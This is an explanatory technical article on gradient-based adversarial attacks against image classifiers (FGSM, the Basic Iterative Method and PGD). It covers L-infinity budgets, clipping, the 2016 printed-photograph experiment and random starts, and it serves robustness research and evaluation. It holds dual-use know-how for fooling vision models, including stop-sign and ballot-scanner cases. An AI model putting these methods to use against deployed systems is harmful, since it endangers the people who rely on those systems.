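# The Basic Iterative Method and projected gradient descent as adversarial attacks, alone and combined with physical transforms

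## Adversarial examples, white-box access and the single sign-gradient step

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are closely related methods of making a neural network misclassify an image. Both alter the image in many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. In their basic form they are digital attacks, in which the attacker feeds the altered file directly to the network. Researchers who study attacks through a printer, projector or camera often use them as a baseline. They compute the alteration digitally, combine it with a model of how the physical world changes an image, and compare the result with that of their own method. The usefulness of this comparison depends largely on where the physical model enters the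 computation. Both BIM and PGD repeat one operation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

### What the attacker wants and knows

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class it has learned. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls an image A adversarial if the model misclassifies it but correctly classifies a clean image C that a person cannot tell apart from A. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, δ. Networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation.

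To search for δ, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the cross-entropy loss J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. To decide how to adjust it, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases (a colour pixel has three values). Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients for training, computes all of these rates in one pass.

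Computing that gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights and can differentiate through it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers. NIST concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but says the reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers can also use white-box methods by computing a perturbation on a substitute model and trying it on the real one.

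An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, so the attacker raises the loss of the correct class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, so the attacker lowers the loss of that class. The difference matters when interpreting success rates, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with many fine-grained classes, may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

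### The L-infinity budget

The L-infinity budget, ε, defines "slightly" as the most by which any single pixel value may differ from the original, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but most software rescales them to between 0 and 1, so the same budget may be written as ε = 8, 8/255 or 0.0314. With this budget, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Values must also stay within the 0 to 255 scale, so a value of 252 can rise by only 3. The 8/255 budget is still commonly used. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for digital attacks on systems that track pedestrians through video.

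Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, explain why L-infinity became the default measure of perturbation size. Attacks that limit the sum of all changes (L1) are strong but leave conspicuous stray pixels, and attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length (L2) look clean but fool fewer models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range of pixel values, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes.

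ε is a weak measure of visibility. It caps the change at each pixel but does not limit how many pixels change, or account for the pattern they form or the image content underneath. *VeilLens* (2026) reports that, of two attacks held to the same 8/255, one produced 7.7 times the perceptual distance of the other on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The first attack altered 99.3% of the pixels and the second 61.3%. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) shows a perturbation of only 4/255 that is visible in flat areas such as sea or sky.

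How often people notice perturbations at the same ε varies widely between studies. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to pick out perturbed photographs of birds. Participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, spotted those of 4/255 more than half the time, and spotted over 80% at 8/255. They had seen sample images beforehand and knew what to look for, which probably raised the rates. But participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) were also looking for perturbations, and they flagged only 27.4% of one attack's images at ε = 8. In a second test in that paper, at ε = 16, people picked out 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. Every image was perturbed and participants had to choose exactly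 half, so these two percentages show only how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other and are not detection rates.

A perturbation of 8/255 looks modest next to benign edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for its attack, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. In the image set of *RAID* (2025), mean LPIPS rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Even a perturbation within 8/255 may not always preserve the true class, as is usually assumed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful perturbations of that size against one unusually robust model "not infrequently" changed what people saw too. A shared ε therefore puts two attacks under the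 same numerical constraint, as a comparison of optimisers requires, but does not establish that they are equally easy to notice.

### Deriving the sign step

The attacker wants the δ that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible while every |δᵢ| stays within ε. For a deep network that problem has no formula. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with an easier one. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image. Close to x, the loss is approximately linear:

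J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right is fixed, so only the sum matters. The budget applies to each pixel separately, and spending it fully on one pixel takes nothing away from the others. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this at every pixel gives FGSM:

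δ = ε · sign(g), or x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted gain in loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, or ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). For a targeted attack, the attacker takes the gradient of the target class's loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, prove the same result in general form and show that the sign step falls short of the best possible perturbation by an amount of order ε². For a smooth loss and a small budget, halving ε cuts this shortfall to roughly a quarter.

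Suppose an attacker applies the single sign-gradient step to a three-pixel image, x = (120, 200, 64) on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of ε = 8. A two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.40. If the gradient is g = (0.02, −0.05, 0.01) per unit of pixel value, the attacker adds 8 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 8 from the second, which gives (128, 192, 72). The predicted increase in loss is 8 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.64. This would raise the loss to 1.04 and lower the probability of the correct class to about 0.35, so the model would output the other class. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry uses the full budget, would be (3.2, −8, 1.6). It would increase the loss by only 0.48 because it changes the first and third pixels by less than the budget allows.

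Real images have far more pixels, which makes the method more effective. If the gradient entries have average size m, the gain for n pixel values is εmn, so it grows with the size of the image even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the gradient entries are equally large, the effects of random ±ε changes mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically about 388 times (the square root of n) smaller than that of the sign step.

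For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. They justify this large budget by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white. FGSM also made a deep convolutional network misclassify 87% of perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 0.1.

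### Where one large step goes wrong

FGSM uses the gradient at x to take a step of size ε, but the gradient may be different at the end of that step. Suppose that in the three-pixel example the loss curves along the second pixel, so that lowering this pixel by t changes the loss by 0.05t − 0.008t². The gradient at the start is the same as before, so FGSM takes the same step. At t = 8, the second pixel now contributes −0.112 instead of the predicted +0.40. The loss ends at 0.53, the correct class keeps a probability of 0.59, and the attack fails. If the attacker had lowered the second pixel by only 3, it would have contributed +0.078, the loss would have reached 0.72, and the probability would have fallen just below one half. The single step overshot a successful perturbation that was well inside the budget. BIM deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each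 one.

The loss of a trained network can curve enough that single-step and multi-step attacks perturb an image in very different directions. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared the two kinds of perturbation on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity should be close to 1 if the loss is linear, but it averaged 0.13, and only 0.02 for a version of the model trained on single-step adversarial examples as a defence. The defended model's gradients were larger than the ordinary model's (0.17 against 0.10), so a flatter loss does not explain its resistance. Instead, its loss surface bent sharply near each image, so the local gradient poorly predicted which perturbations would raise the loss, and the model was still vulnerable to other attacks. Adding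 a small random step before computing the gradient moved the attack past these bends, and also strengthened the single-step attack on undefended models.

Goodfellow and colleagues had presented the success of FGSM as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raised a serious objection to this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper examined the linear pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The two endpoints lay in different pieces, and the network was significantly less linear in that direction than in random ones. FGSM can still work, because a crude linear approximation can give a useful direction, but the finding is one more reason not to rely on a single long step.

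### Putting a physical transform in the way

So far the attacker's file has gone directly into the model. In a physical attack, it first passes through a physical transform T, which covers everything between the file and the model's input, such as printing, lighting, blur and camera processing. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that lens, sensor, distance, angle and illumination all distort what the attacker designed, and that a faint perturbation spread over the whole image is hard for a camera to capture. An attacker can combine a gradient attack with T in three ways.

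In attack-then-transform, the attacker computes the perturbation without the transform and applies the transform afterwards. The search maximises J(x + δ, y), but the model receives T(x + δ). Kurakin and colleagues used this approach when they printed adversarial images and photographed them. They did not model the camera, and they regarded their success rate as a lower bound on what an attack that modelled it could achieve.

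In transform-then-attack, the attacker first applies a transform with preset parameters, such as a fixed amount of blur, and then computes the perturbation on the result. The model receives T(x) + δ, so the perturbation never passes through the transform. The budget ε limits the distance from T(x), so the final image may differ from the original by much more than ε.

In end-to-end optimisation, the attacker maximises J(T(x + δ), y), the loss measured after the transform T. This requires backpropagating gradients through T as well as the network, so the attacker must be able to differentiate T or at least approximate it. For a fixed T and the same budget, the optimal perturbation for this objective is at least as strong as any that attack-then-transform can produce. The attacker can also optimise the transform's settings instead of the pixels. Bouzidi and colleagues did this with simulated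 camera blur and interference stripes, limiting the attack to a plausible range for each physical setting instead of by ε.

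## The Basic Iterative Method and the printed-photograph experiment of 2016

BIM replaces the single FGSM step of size ε with many small steps of size α. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, in the paper that reports their photographs of printed adversarial images. Other authors call it iterative FGSM or I-FGSM.

### The update and the clipping formula

The attack starts from the unmodified image, X₀ = X, and repeats one update:

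Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)) }

Xₙ is the image after n steps, and ∇J(Xₙ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixel values. The clip works on each pixel value separately. If x is the original value of a pixel and x′ the value that the step proposes, then

Clip(x′) = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } }

The inner maximum raises x′ if it is below x − ε or 0, and the outer minimum lowers it if it is above x + ε or 255. Otherwise, x′ is unchanged.

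Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. The number of steps is 1.25ε up to ε = 16 and ε + 4 above that, so the attack takes 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. They chose this rule heuristically to let a pixel change by the full ε while keeping the amount of computation manageable. A pixel that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to change by that much. At ε = 8, the two extra steps allow for one step in the opposite direction, since nine steps up and one down give a net change of 8.

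These settings vary between attacks called BIM. CleverHans, a widely used attack library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, lets users choose ε, the step size and the number of steps, and its developers ask researchers to report the values they chose. Some choices are far from the original ones. For example, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same update on stop signs with α = 10 and 20 steps. The PGD attack usually differs from BIM only in starting from a random point within the budget.

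### Two pixels, ten steps

Suppose an attacker runs BIM with ε = 8 and therefore 10 steps. One pixel starts at 100, and its gradient is positive for seven steps and negative for the last three. Another starts at 252, and its gradient turns negative after eight steps.

| Step | Sign, first pixel | Value | Sign, second pixel | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | | 252 |
| 1 | + | 101 | + | 253 |
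| 2 | + | 102 | + | 254 |
| 3 | + | 103 | + | 255 |
| 4 | + | 104 | + | 255 |
| 5 | + | 105 | + | 255 |
| 6 | + | 106 | + | 255 |
| 7 | + | 107 | + | 255 |
| 8 | − | 106 | + | 255 |
| 9 | − | 105 | − | 254 |
| 10 | − | 104 | − | 253 |

The pixel that started at 100 rises to 107, then falls and ends at 104, never reaching the limits of its budget, 92 and 108. FGSM would have moved it straight to 108 based on the first gradient. The gradient's sign can flip like this because the loss peaks at some value of that pixel, or because changes to the other pixels have altered how the network responds to this one.

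The pixel that started at 252 could reach 260 under the budget alone, but the valid range ends at 255. At step 4 the update gives 256, which the formula clips to min{255, 260, max{0, 244, 256}} = 255. The pixel stays at 255 until its gradient turns negative, then immediately gets darker. If the attacker clipped only after the last step, the value would climb to 260, fall to 258, and be clipped to 255, even though the last two gradients were negative. The attacker would also have computed several gradients on an image with a pixel value above 255, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

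### Aiming at the least likely class

In its basic form BIM is untargeted. The targeted version that Kurakin and colleagues introduced alongside it aims at the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

y_LL = the class y with the smallest p(y | X)

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL)) }

As in targeted FGSM, the attacker subtracts the step. The step size, number of steps and clip stay the same, and the attacker picks the least likely class, y_LL, once at the start. On ImageNet this class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes a gross error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

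The least-likely-class method is by far the strongest of the three attacks on digital files. A second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), used identical settings on an Inception v3 network that classified about 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly. At ε = 16, the network's accuracy was 25.9% under BIM and 0.7% under the least-likely-class method. At ε = 2, the figures were 31.4% and 23.3%. Under FGSM, accuracy stayed between 31% and 37% from ε = 2 to ε = 32, so a bigger budget hardly helped that attack.

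### From file to paper to phone

The printed-photograph experiment also used Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues printed pages of clean images beside their adversarial versions, with QR codes in the corners, at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh office printer. They photographed each page by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. Software then located the QR codes, corrected the perspective, and cropped each image to a square of its original size for the classifier.

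They took the photographs in ordinary indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page, but did not otherwise control distance, angle or lighting. The transform T therefore varied slightly between photographs, but it was mild because they did not try steep angles or bad light.

For each combination of attack and ε, they ran the experiment on two sets of 102 images. In the average case, they chose images at random to estimate how an attacker would fare on an arbitrary image. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the digital attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the predicted class. This corresponds to an attacker who has a copy of the model, tests many images on it and prints the most promising ones.

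They also pointed a phone running a demonstration image-recognition app at printed pictures of a washing machine. The app recognised the clean print but misclassified the adversarial ones, although they had computed the perturbations without access to the app's model. The demonstration used one image and does not provide a success rate.

### Counting what the photograph undoes

To separate the effect of the photograph from the strength of the attack, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the model assigns image X to its true class y, and 0 otherwise. For n images,

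d = Σ C(Xᵏ, yᵏ) · [1 − C(Xᵏ_adv, yᵏ)] · C(T(Xᵏ_adv), yᵏ) / Σ C(Xᵏ, yᵏ) · [1 − C(Xᵏ_adv, yᵏ)]

where both sums run over the images k = 1 to n. The denominator counts the images on which the digital attack worked, meaning that the model was right before it and wrong after it. The numerator counts those among them that the model classifies correctly again once they have gone through T. Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, the attack fools it on 60 of these, and the photograph restores the right answer on 24. The destruction rate is 24/60, or 40%. The 20 images that the model got wrong from the start do not enter.

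The rates below are for top-1 classification, which looks only at the model's first choice.

| ε | FGSM, average | FGSM, prefiltered | BIM, average | BIM, prefiltered | Least likely, average | Least likely, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
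| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

At every ε, and in both selections, FGSM perturbations survived best and least-likely-class perturbations worst, the reverse of the digital order. With about a hundred images per cell, a rate of 60% has a sampling margin of about ten percentage points either way. The average-case rates are based on even fewer images, because only successful attacks count. Some differences between neighbouring cells could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps between the prefiltered rates at ε = 16 (5.1%, 60.0% and 87.5%) are far too wide for that.

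Top-5 classification counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five most likely classes. Destruction rates are generally higher on this measure, since photographing the image only has to return the true class to the top five. For the prefiltered images at ε = 16, the rates were 39.4% for FGSM, 87.8% for BIM and 97.9% for the least-likely-class method.

The total error rate matters as well as the destruction rate, because a low destruction rate is of little use to an attacker whose method rarely works in the first place. In the average case at ε = 16, the model misclassified 63.6% of the photographed FGSM images, 51.0% of the BIM images and 40.0% of the least-likely-class images. Some of these errors were not caused by the attacks, since the model also misclassified between 20% and 29% of the clean images photographed alongside them. After subtracting the clean errors,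 FGSM added about 43 percentage points, BIM 24 and the least-likely-class method 11. Wiyatno and colleagues describe BIM as the first method shown to be effective with printed examples. That description is fair but incomplete, because FGSM, the simpler attack that BIM was designed to improve on, worked better on printed images in the same experiment.

### Brightness, blur and compression

Photographing a print changes many properties of the image at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also applied transforms one at a time in software to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the destruction rate for each. At ε = 16, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM images and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class images. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks, but no transform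 destroyed every adversarial example. FGSM images were again the most robust and least-likely-class images the least.

Much of the difference comes from how each transform changes pixel values. Changing the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, and changing the contrast multiplies all differences between pixels by the same factor. Both leave the pattern of the perturbation intact, except where values hit 0 or 255. Blur replaces each pixel with an average over its neighbours, so adjacent changes of +8 and −8 cancel out. JPEG compression also discards this kind of fine detail.

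In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) ran a similar test on handwritten digits and reached a much more dismissive conclusion, calling adversarial examples an academic curiosity for text. They imitated a scanner by shifting, blurring and cropping the digits and adding noise. Together, these changes restored the correct label on 79.7% of 10,000 FGSM images. Just cropping one pixel and resizing restored 78.3%, while noise alone restored 28.4%. Converting the digits to pure black and white restored 99.2%.

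Part of the contrast with the 5.1% on printed ImageNet pictures comes from how they made the digit images. They raised ε for each digit only until the network misclassified it. Such an image lies just beyond the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push it back. The prefiltered FGSM images used the full ε of 16, and for each one the network assigned a wrong class a probability of at least 0.8. The destruction rate therefore depends on how far past the boundary the attack moved the image, as well as on the transform.

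### Why the stronger digital attack did worse on paper

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversed order to the kind of perturbation that iterative attacks produce. FGSM makes a single coarse change to the whole image. An iterative attack repeatedly adjusts each pixel in response to changes in the others, so its effect comes to depend on subtle co-adaptation between exact pixel values. Printing and photographing the image change those values slightly and independently, which is enough to destroy the co-adaptation.

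Their best evidence is that prefiltering unexpectedly raised BIM's destruction rate. Prefiltering should help the attacker, since it selects images on which the model is confidently wrong. At ε = 16, it lowered the destruction rate for FGSM from 12.5% to 5.1% but raised it for BIM from 40.4% to 60.0%. If high confidence under BIM comes from especially fine co-adaptation, selecting for confidence also selects the most fragile images.

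A simpler possible reason is that BIM perturbations are fainter on average than FGSM perturbations at the same ε, and a printer loses faint patterns more easily. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while BIM leaves many of them partway, like the pixel that ended at 104. The experiment did not match the attacks on average perturbation size, so it cannot rule this out. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. BIM at ε = 16 probably changes pixels by more on average than FGSM at ε = 2, which changes each by only 2, because twenty unit steps would move a pixel by about 3.5 on average even if their directions were random. Yet the photograph destroyed 60.0% of the prefiltered BIM images and 49.5% of the prefiltered FGSM images at these settings.

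The same order appears when the network changes instead of the image. In their second paper, Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one network at ε = 16, kept those that fooled it, and tested them on three others in the Inception family. Depending on the pair of networks, 47% to 59% of FGSM examples also fooled the other network, compared with 30% to 46% of BIM examples and 9% to 15% of least-likely-class examples. They suggested that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not investigate further. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the same explanation and adds that FGSM underfits because its linear approximation of the loss is inaccurate.

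Transfer rates, like destruction rates, count only examples that worked at the start, which can make the weaker attack look better. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all 1,000 images instead, perturbations from one Inception v3 network made a second copy misclassify 52% of images with FGSM and 51% with BIM. BIM lost a larger share of its successes in transfer but had started with more of them. In the photograph experiment, BIM's total error rates did not catch up with FGSM's in this way.

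### How far the order carries over

The 2016 experiment used one printer, one phone and one classifier. A year later, Lu and colleagues measured the destruction rate on printed stop signs photographed from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and found that neither FGSM nor the iterative method consistently had the lower rate. Against YOLO, a network that locates objects in a scene, the rate at 0.5 metres was 78% for FGSM images and 32% for iterative ones. At 1.5 metres the rates were 82% and 86%. Against a traffic-sign classifier, they were 70% and 60% at 0.5 metres, and 22% and 67% at 1.5 metres.

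These figures are rough. The classifier test used 30 images, and the FGSM budget was 51, which is very visible. YOLO found the clean printed signs in only 65% of photographs at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres, so the attack did not necessarily cause it to miss a sign. Still, the figures show that the order found in 2016 is not a general property of the attacks. Lu and colleagues point to the coarser pattern of the perturbations computed against the classifier, which made them more recognisable from further away than those computed against YOLO.

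The broader finding, that an attack's success on digital files poorly predicts its success on paper, has held up better. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images of the bubbles that voters fill in on ballots. One of their attacks was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, it reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, to zero on digital files. After printing and scanning, both networks classified every one of those images correctly. Against VGG-16, an attack that limits the sum of all changes (L1) was weaker on files, where it left an accuracy of 50.0%, but it was the most effective of six attacks after printing, where it left an accuracy of 70.8%.

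By contrast, the L-infinity attack on CaiT, a transformer network, was almost as effective in print, with CaiT's accuracy at 50.0% on files and 54.0% on scans. The scans also passed through a denoising network that the attack did not account for, so printing and scanning alone do not explain the failures on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an earlier study of the same task with the same kind of denoiser, reports a similar difference between models. For two of its networks, a larger ε sometimes made the printed attack less effective, which the paper attributes to computing the perturbations without knowledge of the print-and-scan noise.

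Kurakin and colleagues also chose to compute their attacks without accounting for the transform, which they applied afterwards. Their success rates are therefore only a lower bound, and don't show how much an attacker would gain by modelling the camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* by repeating the set-up with the printer and camera inside the attack loop.

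## Projected gradient descent with random starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the BIM iteration from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it a standard attack, although the paper is mainly about training networks that withstand attacks.

### The problem that PGD approximates

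Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over the data. FGSM and BIM also approximately solve the inner maximisation, which is the only part an attacker needs. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make the worst-case loss small.

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the perturbation budget, and PGD climbs towards one of them. The loss it reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum within the budget, and a network that withstands PGD may still be vulnerable to a better search. The method is called "descent" because optimisation is conventionally written as minimisation, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

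### The algorithm line by line

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps K and a number of starts R, and then does the following:

1. Draw a random number uᵢ between −ε and ε for each pixel value, and set x₀ = x + u, clipped to the valid range of 0 to 255.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, g = ∇J(xₜ, y).
3. Take a sign step, z = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. Project z onto the set of allowed images, which gives xₜ₊₁.
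5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Repeat lines 1 to 5 from new random points until the attack has used all R starts, and keep the most successful image.

Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, implements the first five lines. Its defaults are ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps. With these settings, a pixel with an original value of 100 and a random offset of −5.3 starts at 94.7. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel rises by 2 per step and reaches 106.7 after six steps. The seventh step would bring it to 108.7, but the projection lowers it to 108, where it stays.

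Random starts usually give pixels fractional values, which an 8-bit image file cannot store. An attacker who wants to print or project the image has to round these values and should check that the rounded image still fools the model. BIM with a step of 1 avoids this problem because it moves pixel values from one whole number to the next.

Line 6 does not define "most successful", and libraries differ even on which image to keep from a single run. Torchattacks returns the last image, which does not always have the highest loss because a fixed-length sign step can overshoot a maximum. ARES, another attack library, can keep the best image, but this option is off by default. In an older version of Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, a run stops at the first image that the model misclassifies. The attack also searches over ε by default, so the value that a user enters is only a starting point.

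Stopping early saves computation on digital files but can weaken a physical baseline, because the first misclassified image may lie barely past the boundary between two classes, like the fragile handwritten digits of Graese and colleagues. Running all K steps usually raises the loss further and gives the attack more margin before the image passes through a printer or camera.

### Why projection is the same as clipping

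To project z onto a set means to find the point q in the set that is closest to z, which minimises

(q₁ − z₁)² + (q₂ − z₂)² + … + (qₙ − zₙ)²

For an L-infinity budget, the set contains every image whose pixel values satisfy lᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ hᵢ, where lᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) and hᵢ = min(255, xᵢ + ε). Each squared term and each constraint involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately, and the result is the same clip that BIM uses. If zᵢ lies between lᵢ and hᵢ, the best choice is qᵢ = zᵢ, which makes the term zero. If zᵢ is above hᵢ, the closest allowed value is hᵢ, and if it is below lᵢ, the closest is lᵢ.

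Torchattacks clips twice, first to the budget and then to the valid range. This gives the same result as clipping once to the overlap of the two intervals, because the original value xᵢ lies inside both.

Clipping works only because the L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately. With an L-infinity budget of 8, projection changes the perturbation (12, −3, 5) to (8, −3, 5). A Euclidean budget instead limits the length of the whole perturbation, so projection shrinks every entry by the same factor, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) explains. With a Euclidean budget of 8, the same perturbation becomes about (7.2, −1.8, 3.0).

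### How PGD differs from BIM

The two attacks differ only in the starting point, which is x for BIM and x + u for PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their report on a 2017 contest, object to the name PGD because it does not distinguish the two attacks. Projected gradient descent was already the name of a much more general optimisation method, and BIM uses the gradient and projects in the same way.

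BIM and PGD are easily confused, even in software manuals. Nicolae and colleagues state in their manual that their library implements BIM as PGD without random initialisation, and that BIM projects its result after every step. But in the next section, they give projection after every step as the main difference between PGD and BIM.

A paper that reports a "PGD baseline" may in fact have run BIM, depending on the library and its version:

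| Library | Random start in its PGD attack by default |
|---|---|
| Torchattacks | Yes |
| CleverHans | Yes |
| ARES | Yes |
| Foolbox, current version | Yes |
| Foolbox, older version | No, a separate attack called RandomPGD adds it |
| Captum | No |

In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues write that a random start significantly improves BIM. Later measurements show little benefit from a single random start. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a seven-step attack against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. The network classified 43.2% of images correctly when the attack started from a random point and 43.27% when it started from the original image.

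Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, even found PGD slightly less successful than BIM. On 1,000 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-34, BIM succeeded 99.6% of the time and PGD 98.7%. Their settings probably explain the difference. Both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, so no pixel could move more than ε in total. If a pixel's gradient always has the same sign, BIM moves it to the edge of the allowed range. PGD may start the pixel too far from that edge to reach it, and on average the pixel ends at only 0.75ε. The range is 2ε wide, so an attack with a random start needs more or larger steps to reach every part of it.

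Randomness helps mainly by making restarts useful. BIM is deterministic, so running it again on the same image and network gives the same result, whereas each PGD run can end at a different local maximum. An evaluator can then count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for another attack library, evaluates robustness this way.

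A random start can also move the attack past the sharp curvature in the loss that Tramèr and colleagues found near the original image in models trained on single-step attacks.

### The 2017 evidence on many starts

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested how much the attack's result depends on the random starting point. They attacked both ordinary networks and networks they had trained on PGD examples. The budget was ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10.

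They first plotted 20 runs from random points around the same image. The loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five example images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow distribution without outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks, but just as concentrated.

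The runs found different perturbations. Their final points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two final points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore contained many separate maxima of similar height.

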